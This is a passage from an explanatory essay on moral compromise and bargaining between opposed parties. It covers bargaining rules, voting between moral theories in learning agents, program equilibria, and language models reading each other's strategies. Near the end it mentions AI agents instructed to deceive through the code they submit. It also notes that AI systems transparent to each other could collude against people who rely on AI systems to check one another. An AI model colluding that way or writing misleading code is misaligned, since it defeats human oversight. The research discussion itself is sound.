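With more than two sides, there are more rules to choose from. Tomasik cites the game theorist Sergiu Hart's comparison of three ways to extend bargaining to larger groups. The three are based on different principles and can divide the gains differently.

### Comparing one side's utility with the other's

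To justify the equal-gains rule, unlike the other two bargaining rules, we need a reason to think that a point for the welfarists is worth as much as a point for the ecologists. If the ecologists write their utilities on a scale from 0 to 200 instead, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same agreement as before, but the equal-gains solution moves from 30.6 to 35.2 for the welfarists, although nobody's preferences have changed. The weights that lead to Nash's point also change with the scale, from 0.40 and 0.60 to about 0.57 and 0.43, as Rebecca's threshold for giving to Oxfam did.

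We can't determine from people's choices which scale is right. Choices between gambles show where a deal falls between defeat and victory for one person, but not whether victory matters more to an ecologist than to a welfarist. Setting defeat at 0 and victory at 100 for both assumes that the difference between defeat and victory matters equally to each, and anyone who does this has to defend that assumption as a moral or practical judgement.

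Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a standard for compromise between two parties choosing a policy. Each party's score for a policy is the share of all possible policies that the party likes no better. The compromise is the policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. Their example is the quarrel between Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, who shared the consulship of Rome in 59 BC. Policies run from 0, which Caesar wants, to 1, which Bibulus wants.

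Suppose Caesar's utility from policy *x* is 1 − *x* and Bibulus's is √*x*. The policy that gives them equal utility is about 0.38. But *x* ranks the policies in the same order as √*x*, and if we use *x* as Bibulus's utility instead, their utilities are equal at 0.5. Echenique and Núñez's measure gives 0.5 with either formula, because it uses only the rankings.

They also designed a procedure, the multimatum, for reaching this compromise. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or replies with a set of his own, which must be at least as large, and Caesar then has to pick from that. If Caesar offers only the policies from 0 to 0.3, Bibulus can reply with 0.7 to 1, and Caesar will pick 0.7. If he offers 0 to 0.6, Bibulus will pick 0.6. Caesar does best by offering 0 to 0.5, which leads to 0.5. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly general conditions, rational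 players always reach a compromise of this kind. The senate could impose the procedure without knowing what either consul wants.

But someone has to decide how to measure the size of a set of policies. If the senate counted the policies from 0 to 0.2 as half of the total, the compromise would move to 0.2. Echenique and Núñez prove that the right measure can justify any efficient policy that is neither party's ideal, and they say they haven't solved the ethical problem of comparing people. Their method also ignores how strongly each party feels. If Caesar had an 80% chance of imposing his favourite policy, he might well refuse to take part, so the senate would need enough power to make him.

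### Voting between moral theories

A single agent faces a similar problem if it is unsure which moral theory is right. Utilitarianism and a theory based on strict rules may both deserve some weight in its decisions, but there is no obvious way to convert one theory's units into the other's. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested two voting rules for this situation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They trained agents in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. Each theory's influence was supposed to depend on the agent's credence in it (how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be right), not on the size of the numbers the theory uses.

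In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let the trolley hit *X* people. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The rule-based theory, a form of deontology, counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing the man as especially bad.

| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
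| **Utilitarian value** | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| **Deontological value** | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If *X* is large, switching looks like the natural compromise, because utilitarians consider it nearly as good as pushing and deontologists consider it much better.

Under the rule that Ecoffet and Lehman call Nash voting, after Nash equilibrium rather than Nash's bargaining solution, each theory has its own learning agent with the same budget of votes, and the votes are weighted by credence. Apart from minor artefacts, this rule never led to switching, the compromise option. Each voter put all its votes on its favourite option, so even a slight lead in credence let one theory decide the outcome. When the voters trained without information about which theory they would face, the compromise sometimes won.

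The other rule, variance voting, uses the theories' actual values, which rules out tactical voting. It rescales them by variance normalisation, the method Oesterheld suggested for distant agents. Suppose ten people are on the track and the agent has equal credence in both theories. If we rescale the values for this one choice, switching scores 0.97 in total, and both other options score below zero. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, an agent using variance voting switched whenever the credences were fairly close.

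Under variance voting, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision, a problem that Nash voting avoided in the same test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to a simpler trolley problem, with a value of −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory would ever choose it, but it stretched the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between hitting one person and hitting several shrank to almost nothing. In many cases, the agent changed from switching tracks to doing nothing. Real parties using this rule could gain influence by adding options that their opponents find much worse than they do themselves. Variance voting also ignores what each side would get without an agreement, as Treutlein's objection to the same kind of rescaling showed. This matters more for two political movements than for theories inside one agent, which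 can't walk away.

### What people judge to be a fair compromise

The mathematics shows what each rule assumes but not which assumptions people accept. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to choose between proposals for improving local healthcare. Each question described three equally large groups and three proposals, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

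| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding up the benefits favours proposal 2, while multiplying them, as Nash's rule does, favours proposal 3. Other questions concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum had the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume. The rest saw either both charts or neither. Each condition had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to questions on which the two rules disagreed.

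| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 | 26 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 |
| Both | 158 | 24 |
| None | 116 | 37 |

People preferred the proposal with the largest product even when the chart made the largest sum stand out. When the methods led to different choices, people also preferred it to the proposal that did most for the worst-off group, and to those favoured by versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers without charts picked it, compared with at least 85 of 132 in each of the other conditions.

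These results show that people don't simply add up dollars or days, but they could still be adding up utilities, because savings may have diminishing returns. If the value of a saving grows with its square root, proposal 3 is worth 21.4 in total and proposal 2 is worth 21.1, so someone who adds up utilities would also choose proposal 3. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms.

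The participants were also outsiders judging between groups of equal size, and no group could do better by refusing to compromise. Their answers are therefore little evidence of whether a side with an 80% chance of winning deserves more than its opponent, and none of what people accept when their own interests are at stake.

Moore and colleagues gave the same questions to several language models. GPT-4, the best of those they tested, preferred the proposal with the largest product even more strongly than people did. But both rules favoured the same proposal on the questions with benefits of 1, 51 and 101, and GPT-4 picked that proposal more often than chance in only one of the four conditions. So its apparent agreement with people may not come from applying either rule.

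### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Two parties who both want a fair compromise can still disagree about what would be fair. Räikkä describes two colleagues who find eight bottles of champagne on a shore. One is a wine expert and sincerely believes she should have all eight, because she would enjoy them most. The other thinks they should have four each. They ask a passer-by to suggest a fair compromise.

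The passer-by thinks an equal split would be right, but it would require no concession from the team member, and the leader would reject it and take everything. She could instead suggest five bottles for the leader and three for the team member, the closest available division to an equal one, or six and two, which is halfway between their claims. Peter Jones and Ian O'Flynn object to splitting the difference, arguing that a person's mistake about her fair share can't change what that share is.

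Räikkä gives a moderate defence of the six-two split, arguing that the leader's view isn't absurd, that she would be acting against her conscience if she accepted an equal split, and that the passer-by could be mistaken. He admits that this doesn't refute Jones and O'Flynn. It also isn't clear what splitting the difference means. At six and two, each colleague gives up two bottles, but that is a quarter of the leader's claim and half of the team member's.

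*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies what happens when artificial agents learn different ideas of fairness and then meet without a mediator. One of its games is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Suppose that going to Bach together is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while going to Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the largest total and Stravinsky the most equal result. Tossing a coin to decide where both go gives them averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product when multiplied together. If one agent aims for the largest total and the other for equality, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

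Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents using two learning methods, then matched agents from different pairs. In one method, LOLA, each agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In the other, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishes a partner that stops cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched LOLA agents still cooperated. In the repeated concert game, different pairs had settled on different concerts, so many of the newly matched agents failed to cooperate.

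They found the same problem in a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins. The players maximise their total reward by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more than the other. A standard that penalises inequality therefore lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a coin alone. Agents trained to maximise the total could mistake this for cheating and punish it. In both games, agents performed slightly worse with new partners who shared their standard of fairness, and much worse with new partners who didn't.

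Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If an agent saw that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only behaviour that fit no acceptable standard. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

This flexibility can be exploited, because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one. Each side therefore has a reason to accept only its own favourite, and if both do, the original conflict remains. Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem cannot be completely avoided. If two agents follow different standards and neither can be exploited, each can expect at most what it would get under the standard that suits it less. With the concert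 payoffs above, that means at most 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, which is worse for both than tossing a coin.

### Accepting unfair offers without rewarding them

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to save part of the gain. Suppose two agents will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can make binding agreements. Each gets 12 if both cooperate throughout and 8 if both defect throughout. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, but the second sincerely thinks the first should get 11 and itself 13.

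If the first agent accepts 11 for itself and 13 for the second, it gives others a reason to develop ideas of fairness that favour themselves. If it refuses everything except 12 each, both may end up with 8. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like 10 for itself and 11 for the second agent. The second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got from an equal split, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness, but both still do better than 8. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one.

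An agent can apply the same rule by sometimes refusing offers. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, both get nothing. If the responder thinks 5 each is fair, she can refuse lower offers just often enough that the proposer does no better on average than by offering 5.

| Units offered to her | Units the proposer keeps | She accepts with a probability just under | Her expected units |
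|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.6 |

In each case, the proposer expects slightly less than the 5 units an equal offer would have brought. If he offered 4 because he thought it was fair, they still reach a deal about five times out of six. The rule also discourages the person receiving the offer from exaggerating what she is owed. If she decides that 7 units are rightfully hers, she will accept an equal split less than 60% of the time, so she can expect less than 3 units instead of 5.

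One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart, suggested giving each side exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round game, that would be 11 for the first agent and 12 for the second, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Neither could gain by overstating its own share, because that share would depend only on the other's view. But understating the other's share would also carry no penalty, so an agent with even a slight wish to harm its partner would have reason to do it. Yudkowsky's rule adds a small penalty that removes this incentive.

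He assumes that each side already has a view of what is fair, which his rule doesn't settle. A side can then apply the rule without comparing units, because it only has to check whether the other side does worse, by that other side's own values, than it would have done under the fair deal. That check has to include the other side's alternatives. If a proposer whose offer is refused can easily find someone else who will accept it, the refusal leaves him almost no worse off.

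## What keeps a compromise from breaking down?

After two sides agree on terms, either can still gain by breaking them. Rebecca, for example, would gain 0.7 by secretly funding gun rights after all. Unless she feels morally bound to keep the agreement, her choice depends on how much she would lose later by breaking it.

### The value of future cooperation

Suppose she and Christopher face the same choice every year. They agree to give to Oxfam each time, and if either of them breaks the agreement, both permanently return to campaigning. Let *δ* be how much next year counts for each of them compared with this year. It may be below 1 because they care less about later years, or because the arrangement could end for some unrelated reason, such as one of them changing jobs.

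If both keep the agreement, each gets *b* − *c* every year, which adds up to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) when each year counts *δ* times as much as the one before. If Rebecca breaks it, she gets *b* this year, because Christopher still gives to Oxfam, and 0 every year after that. She therefore keeps the agreement when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b*

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*, which is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. If *δ* is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 6 to her and breaking it is worth 1.3. If *δ* is 0.5, keeping it is worth only 1.2, so she cheats. The threshold is the same as for her degree of morality, but here she needs no moral preferences, as long as she would lose more by cheating than she would gain.

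The parties also must not know in advance when their cooperation will end. If both know that the fifth year will be the last, neither has anything to lose by campaigning that year. Both can foresee this, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Ord says that checking up on each other turns a moral trade into a repeated dilemma of unknown length, which gives the parties a reason to keep their word if they expect enough rounds to come.

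The calculation assumes that Christopher always notices a breach. If he notices only some of the time, Rebecca gains 0.7 for certain by breaching and only risks losing the later years, so she must give those years more weight for the compromise to hold.

| Chance that he notices a breach | Lowest *δ* at which she keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.92 |

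Christopher may also see a breach where there was none. Suppose both are honest, but each has a 5% chance every year of losing the receipt that proves the gift. If any missing receipt ends the arrangement for good, it will probably collapse within seven years.

A shorter punishment wastes less cooperation. If *δ* is 0.9 and a missing receipt suspends the arrangement for two years, a cheater gains 0.7 and loses about 0.79, allowing for the chance that a false alarm would have suspended it anyway. The loss is just enough to deter cheating, and an honest pair would still cooperate about 84% of the time. A one-year suspension would be too short because a cheater would lose less than 0.7.

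Tomasik takes similar advice from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The successful strategies tended not to defect first, answered defection with defection, and did not try to outscore their partners. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should offer cooperation first and temporarily withdraw it from anyone who doesn't return it. He recognises that this advice helps less when one decision matters more than all the later ones. A race to control the first artificial general intelligence is a one-off dilemma, though the rivals will have many smaller chances to cooperate along the way.

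### Deposits and penalties

When the value of future cooperation isn't enough to deter cheating, Ord suggests that both sides put money in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if they break the deal. A large enough deposit can work even when cheats are rarely caught. If Rebecca would gain 0.7 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being found out, her deposit must be worth at least 3.5 to her, which means $3,500 if she would otherwise give the money to gun rights.

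The forfeit could be half as large if the money went to gun control, because she would lose 1 for each $1,000 her own campaign didn't get and another 1 for each $1,000 the gun control campaign got. But Christopher would then have a reason to accuse her falsely.

Contract law works similarly. Ord points out that courts don't force an actor to make a film he has signed a contract for, but he risks losing money if he refuses. Nobody could legally force Paul to give up meat either, but he could agree to forfeit a deposit if he ate it.

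For a single pair of gifts, the third party could collect both and send them to Oxfam together. A promise about a diet is harder to secure, because someone has to find out what Paul eats. The deposit must also be larger when the temptation to break the agreement is greater. A political faction about to take control of a country has little reason to care about losing a deposit, especially if it will soon control the courts and banks that hold it.

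### Would they have done it anyway?

Checks and deposits help with what Ord calls factual trust, the confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria also needs counterfactual trust, the confidence that Paul wouldn't have given up meat without the deal. If he was about to become a vegetarian anyway, she is giving away 1% of her income for a change she would have got for nothing.

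The same doubt can spoil the Oxfam deal. Suppose Rebecca thinks there is a probability *r* that Christopher would give to Oxfam without an agreement. If she keeps campaigning, she expects 1.3*r*, while the deal would give her 0.6 for certain. She should refuse the deal if *r* is above 0.46, even if she is sure that he will keep his word.

Contracts don't solve this problem. A court could investigate what Paul ate last year, but there is no record of what he would have eaten if he had never met Victoria. Paul himself may not know. He might be fairly sure that he wasn't going to become a vegetarian this year but have no idea what he would have done in ten years. A long relationship makes breach less tempting but also makes this question harder to answer. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest in deals that last about a year, between friends or people whose character is well known.

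In *Counterfactual Trust*, Kaufman (2014) notes that the problem is rare in ordinary trade. People who buy milk don't worry that the shop would otherwise have given it to them for free. The exceptions, he says, are nearly all cases of extortion. Suppose your neighbour plans to add a second storey that would block your view of the sea, and offers to drop the plan if you pay. If the neighbour really wants the extension, but less than you want the view, the payment leaves you both better off. But you can't easily tell a real plan from one the neighbour made up to get your money.

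Moral trade could create similar incentives without anyone making a threat. Kaufman imagines a busy market in promises to be vegetarian, where some people keep eating meat only so that they can sell a promise to stop. Past behaviour is some evidence of what a person would have done without a deal. If Christopher has funded gun control for ten years, he would probably have kept funding it. But this evidence gets weaker the longer the deal lasts, and people who expect to trade later have a reason to build a record that will help them bargain.

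Charities raise the same question when they say a certain sum will save a life, since this implies that the person would die without the donation. Kaufman thinks good evaluators can mostly deal with this by checking both how well a programme works and whether someone else would have paid for it, but private promises have no such evaluators.

He also identifies a risk in giving to a charity that people with very different values support. If Oxfam can use only a limited amount of money, Rebecca and Christopher's gifts may free other donors to give elsewhere. Some of that money could go to gun control, which would make the deal worse for Rebecca than it seemed.

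### When the balance of power shifts

A compromise can also collapse after both sides have kept every promise. When the animal welfarists had a 20% chance of defeating the deep ecologists, the Nash bargaining solution gave them 33 and the ecologists 89. If the welfarists' movement then grows until the two sides are evenly matched, fighting becomes worth 50 to the welfarists, so they will reopen the deal unless something binds them to it. Bargaining again by the same rule would give the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

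If the ecologists foresee this, they may prefer to fight while they are still strong. Suppose a share *f* of what matters to them comes after the shift in power. They expect 89(1 − *f*) + 63*f* from making a deal now and another later, and 80 from fighting now. Fighting is therefore better for them if *f* is more than about 35%.

The welfarists could offer better terms at the start, but even if they conceded everything until the shift, the ecologists would expect only 100(1 − *f*) + 63*f*, which is less than 80 if *f* is above 0.54. Yet both sides would rather keep the original deal forever than fight.

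This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. He argues that when a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, the cause is the two states' inability to commit to a settlement, not the growth itself. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in attacks where striking first gives a state an advantage, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938.

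Some concessions in a moral compromise can give the other side more power in later negotiations. If ecologists let welfarists write the school curriculum, they give up something now and also help the welfarists recruit supporters, which will strengthen the welfarists' position next time. Concessions that leave the balance of power unchanged are safer, even if they seem larger.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them succeeds. A treaty is of little use to a state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful, because the rival could later ignore it.

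Some arrangements can hold a side to a compromise even as it gains power. A court or constitution may be stronger than either party, and if the parties merge into a single successor, neither remains to reopen the deal. Tomasik considers how factions could enforce an agreement across galaxies. Locals might destroy any inspectors, so he thinks it might work better for every galaxy to have a balanced mix of factions that keep one another in check. But a side may become powerful enough to overrule the court or remove the other factions. Tomasik concedes that compromise is much harder to maintain once one faction controls everything.

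A compromise can also last because the stronger side no longer wants to break it. In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people with different outlooks each support an agreement for their own moral reasons. By contrast, he described religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century as a modus vivendi, an agreement each side keeps only because it is useful. Each side thought a ruler should uphold the true religion, so toleration would have ended if either had become strong enough to impose its own.

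The ecologists and welfarists could reach an overlapping consensus about how to treat opponents even if they disagree about wildlife. They might agree, for instance, that a majority shouldn't use its power to shut out a minority. The welfarists would then have a reason to keep some agreements even when they could get more by fighting. But a weak side can benefit from professing such principles without holding them, so the ecologists may not find out whether the welfarists are sincere until the welfarists become strong.

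A consensus also won't protect every deal. The welfarists accepted 33 because they were weak, and they could sincerely believe in sharing power and still think the old deal was unfair. The ecologists could make a settlement last longer by offering more than the balance of power requires, but they would have to give something up now for security they might never need.

### When two sides can exclude a third

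With more than two parties, some of them can abandon a compromise and make one they prefer without the rest. Suppose the ecologists, the welfarists and a faction of farmers are dividing 100 units of land, and any two of them together are strong enough to take it all. Even if equal shares of about 33 seem fair, the ecologists and welfarists could take 50 each and leave the farmers with nothing. The farmers could then offer the ecologists 60 and keep 40, leaving the welfarists with nothing. The welfarists could respond by offering the farmers an even split, and so on.

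No division of the 100 units of land among the three factions is stable. At least one faction has some land, so the other two together have less than 100. Those two could take all 100, keep what they already had and share the rest.

Tomasik notes in his appendix that a deal can leave every faction better off than fighting alone and still be unstable. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by breaking away, and here it is empty. A fair rule such as the Shapley value doesn't fix this. It gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join, which here is a third for each faction, and any two factions can still do better by breaking away together.

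The compromise becomes stable if all three factions can produce much more together than any two can seize. If working together made the land worth 180, each faction could have 60. Any pair would then hold 120 and lose 20 by leaving. If the land were worth 150, equal shares would be barely stable, and any other division would give some pair a reason to leave.

Factions may also keep to a compromise because they foresee what could happen if they broke it. If the ecologists leave an equal split for a deal with the welfarists, the farmers may soon outbid them for the welfarists' support, leaving the ecologists with nothing. A secure 33 may be better for the ecologists than a brief 50, but only if they care enough about the future. A rule requiring all three factions to consent to any change would prevent exclusions in principle, but it would also let each faction hold out for special terms. Two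 factions strong enough to take everything may also be strong enough to abolish the rule.

### Commitments that others can read

Promises would be easier to trust if each side could read the procedure that determines what the other will do. Game theorists have studied this by letting players submit computer programs to play for them. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

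The simplest cooperative program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If Rebecca and Christopher both submit it, each gets 0.6, and neither can gain by switching, because the other's program would then defect. This works even if they play only once. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if two people write slightly different versions of the program, the versions will defect against each other.

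*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It cooperates immediately with a small fixed probability. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program acts against it, then copies that action.

Suppose *ε* is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Rebecca's program will usually run Christopher's, which will usually run Rebecca's, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain is certain to end, after 20 runs on average. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the first program, so both players always cooperate. The chain is occasionally very long, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the program's weaknesses.

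The program also protects Rebecca from exploitation. If Christopher submits one that always defects, hers cooperates only 5% of the time, so he gets 0.065 instead of 0.6. More generally, if his program cooperates with probability *q*, hers cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*. Raising *q* from 0 to 1 costs him *c* and brings him (1 − *ε*)*b*, so he does best by always cooperating if

(1 − *ε*)*b* ≥ *c*

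In this game, *ε* can therefore be as high as 0.46. This limit is the same as the condition for cooperation in the repeated game, with 1 − *ε* in place of *δ*. The program in effect plays a repeated game within a single decision, and Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Other programs look for a proof instead of running a simulation. One cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that this program and the copying program cooperate with each other. Suppose Rebecca submits the copying program and Christopher submits the one that looks for a proof. The argument goes as follows:

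1. If there is a proof that Rebecca's program cooperates, Christopher's program cooperates.
2. If Christopher's program cooperates, so does Rebecca's, because it either cooperates immediately or copies his.
3. So if there is a proof that Rebecca's program cooperates, it does cooperate.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that if a formal system can prove a statement of this last kind, it can also prove that the program cooperates. So the proof exists, Christopher's program relies on it, and both cooperate.

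Oesterheld proves that four such programs all cooperate with each other if their settings are compatible. One of them also requires proof that the other program would usually defect against a program that always defects. If it requires a 99% chance of defection, it won't cooperate with a copying program with an *ε* of 0.05, which defects only 95% of the time. Still, two sides don't have to agree beforehand on a single program, or even on whether to use proofs or simulations.

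Simulation is harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others 95% of the time, each run leads to an average of 1.9 more, and the process may never end. A program also can't easily distinguish another program that defected first from one that was punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. But the players then need a source of random numbers they all trust.

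### Can anyone read a real AI system well enough?

*Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, treats cooperation between programs that read each other's code as a proof of concept, because programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't. Current AI systems are much less transparent than the short programs in these theorems. Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Simulation avoids this problem, since a program can run a network without understanding it. But simulation requires a complete copy of the network, which its owner may want to keep secret, and a way to reproduce the situation in which the network will act.

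A language model could instead read the other side's program and judge what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

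That would be accurate enough for Rebecca and Christopher, if it held in their case. Suppose each submits a program that cooperates only if it judges the other program to be cooperative, and each judgement is right with probability *p*. Rebecca's expected payoff is then 0.6*p*. If she submitted a program that always defected, her expected payoff would be 1.3(1 − *p*). The cooperative program is better for her if *p* is above about 0.68.

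But the strategies in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool the models. The models were also less accurate on programs that involve chance, as Oesterheld's copying program does. Models released since then probably read code better, but they may also be better at writing code that misleads a reader.

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception by having agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. The agents could revise their programs after each round. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to model which types of agent would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could read each other's full code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner admit that real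 agents may not know this much about each other.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in ordinary English rather than code for a game in which one player either splits a sum of money equally with another or keeps it all. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies to determine what the first player's implied. All seven strategies that took account of the other player's text did better than always sharing and always taking. The winning strategy shared with any player who would share with it.

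Glass thinks that formally checking a program an opponent has written to deceive is hopeless in practice. He notes that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A language model can recognise the same strategy in different words, but it will sometimes misread a cooperative one. In Glass's game, being misread hurts a strategy about five times as much as misreading someone else, so strategies do better when they are easy to understand.

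His game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the model carries out whatever the text says. A real agent could publish a generous strategy and follow a different one. Inspecting a program has the same weakness if its owner can replace it afterwards. Each side therefore needs evidence that the strategy or program it read will make the decision, and that nobody can change it before then.

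Even limited information about each other may help agents keep a compromise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that have only such limited information. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and increased cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. They regard this as both a danger and an opportunity, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other's work. Systems that know enough about each other to keep a compromise might also collude against the people who rely on those checks.

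## Does willingness to compromise invite extortion?

An agent whose motives others can see is easier to trust but also easier to blackmail, because they can see what it would make concessions to protect. A threat here is a conditional promise to make things worse by the other side's values unless that side concedes something. In their August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value at all.

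Suppose Alice threatens to make animals suffer unless Bob gives her $10,000, and carrying out the threat would cost her $2,000. If Bob gives in with probability *q*, she expects to make 10,000*q* − 2,000(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above one in six. Threatening Bob can therefore be profitable even if he refuses most of the time. If he gives in half the time, Alice makes $4,000 on average, and the animals suffer the other half of the time. The same threat wouldn't work on someone who doesn't care about animals.

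### Telling an offer from a threat

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had "never been in the picture". This suggests testing for extortion by comparing what the target ends up with to what it would have had if the other party had never been there. Nadia and Joel's coin toss passes this test because Nadia expects 7 from it and would have had no more than 5 without Joel, so he is making her an offer.

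The test works badly for Rebecca and Christopher. If Christopher had never existed, Rebecca would have given her $1,000 to gun rights unopposed, which is worth 1 to her. Under their deal, both give to Oxfam, which is worth 0.6 to her. By this test he has threatened her, although he sincerely believes in gun control and would have funded it anyway. Most bargains between opponents will fail the test because each side would be better off if the other didn't exist.

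A better comparison is with what the other party would have done if it had nothing to gain from the target. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatened action as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. If Christopher would have funded gun control anyway, the deal raises Rebecca's result from 0 to 0.6, and he is offering a trade. If he doesn't care about guns and announced his gift only to stop her campaigning, she would otherwise have had 1, so the deal leaves her 0.4 worse off and he is extorting her. His words and his money are the same in both cases, so Rebecca needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust to tell them apart, and an extortionist has a strong incentive to pretend he deserves it.

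### What carried-out threats could cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of what the future would gain from moral trade. Suppose that, by some moral view, the future would be worth 50 out of a possible 100 without trade and 90 with it, but that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats against that view. If resources spent on threats do as much harm per unit as other resources do good, the threats remove 1 point. If they do 40 times as much, the threats cancel the whole gain from trade. If they do 100 times as much, the future is worth −10.

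A moral view could give harm this much weight because it counts suffering for more than happiness, or because some harms take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them. A view might also count the good and the bad in the future separately, and limit how much the good can be worth but not how much the bad can count against it. Once the good reached its limit, no additional good could make up for a further harm. Even if the bad had an equal limit, a large enough civilisation might reach both, leaving a total of about zero.

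Threats can do damage even when nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Laws might not prevent this, because groups with different values might not agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, and such a system might not last.

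MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, without showing, that carried-out threats would take up a small but meaningful share of resources. They say they haven't looked into the issue much, despite its importance, and that there is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so requires sacrifices.

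### People who pretend to care, or not to

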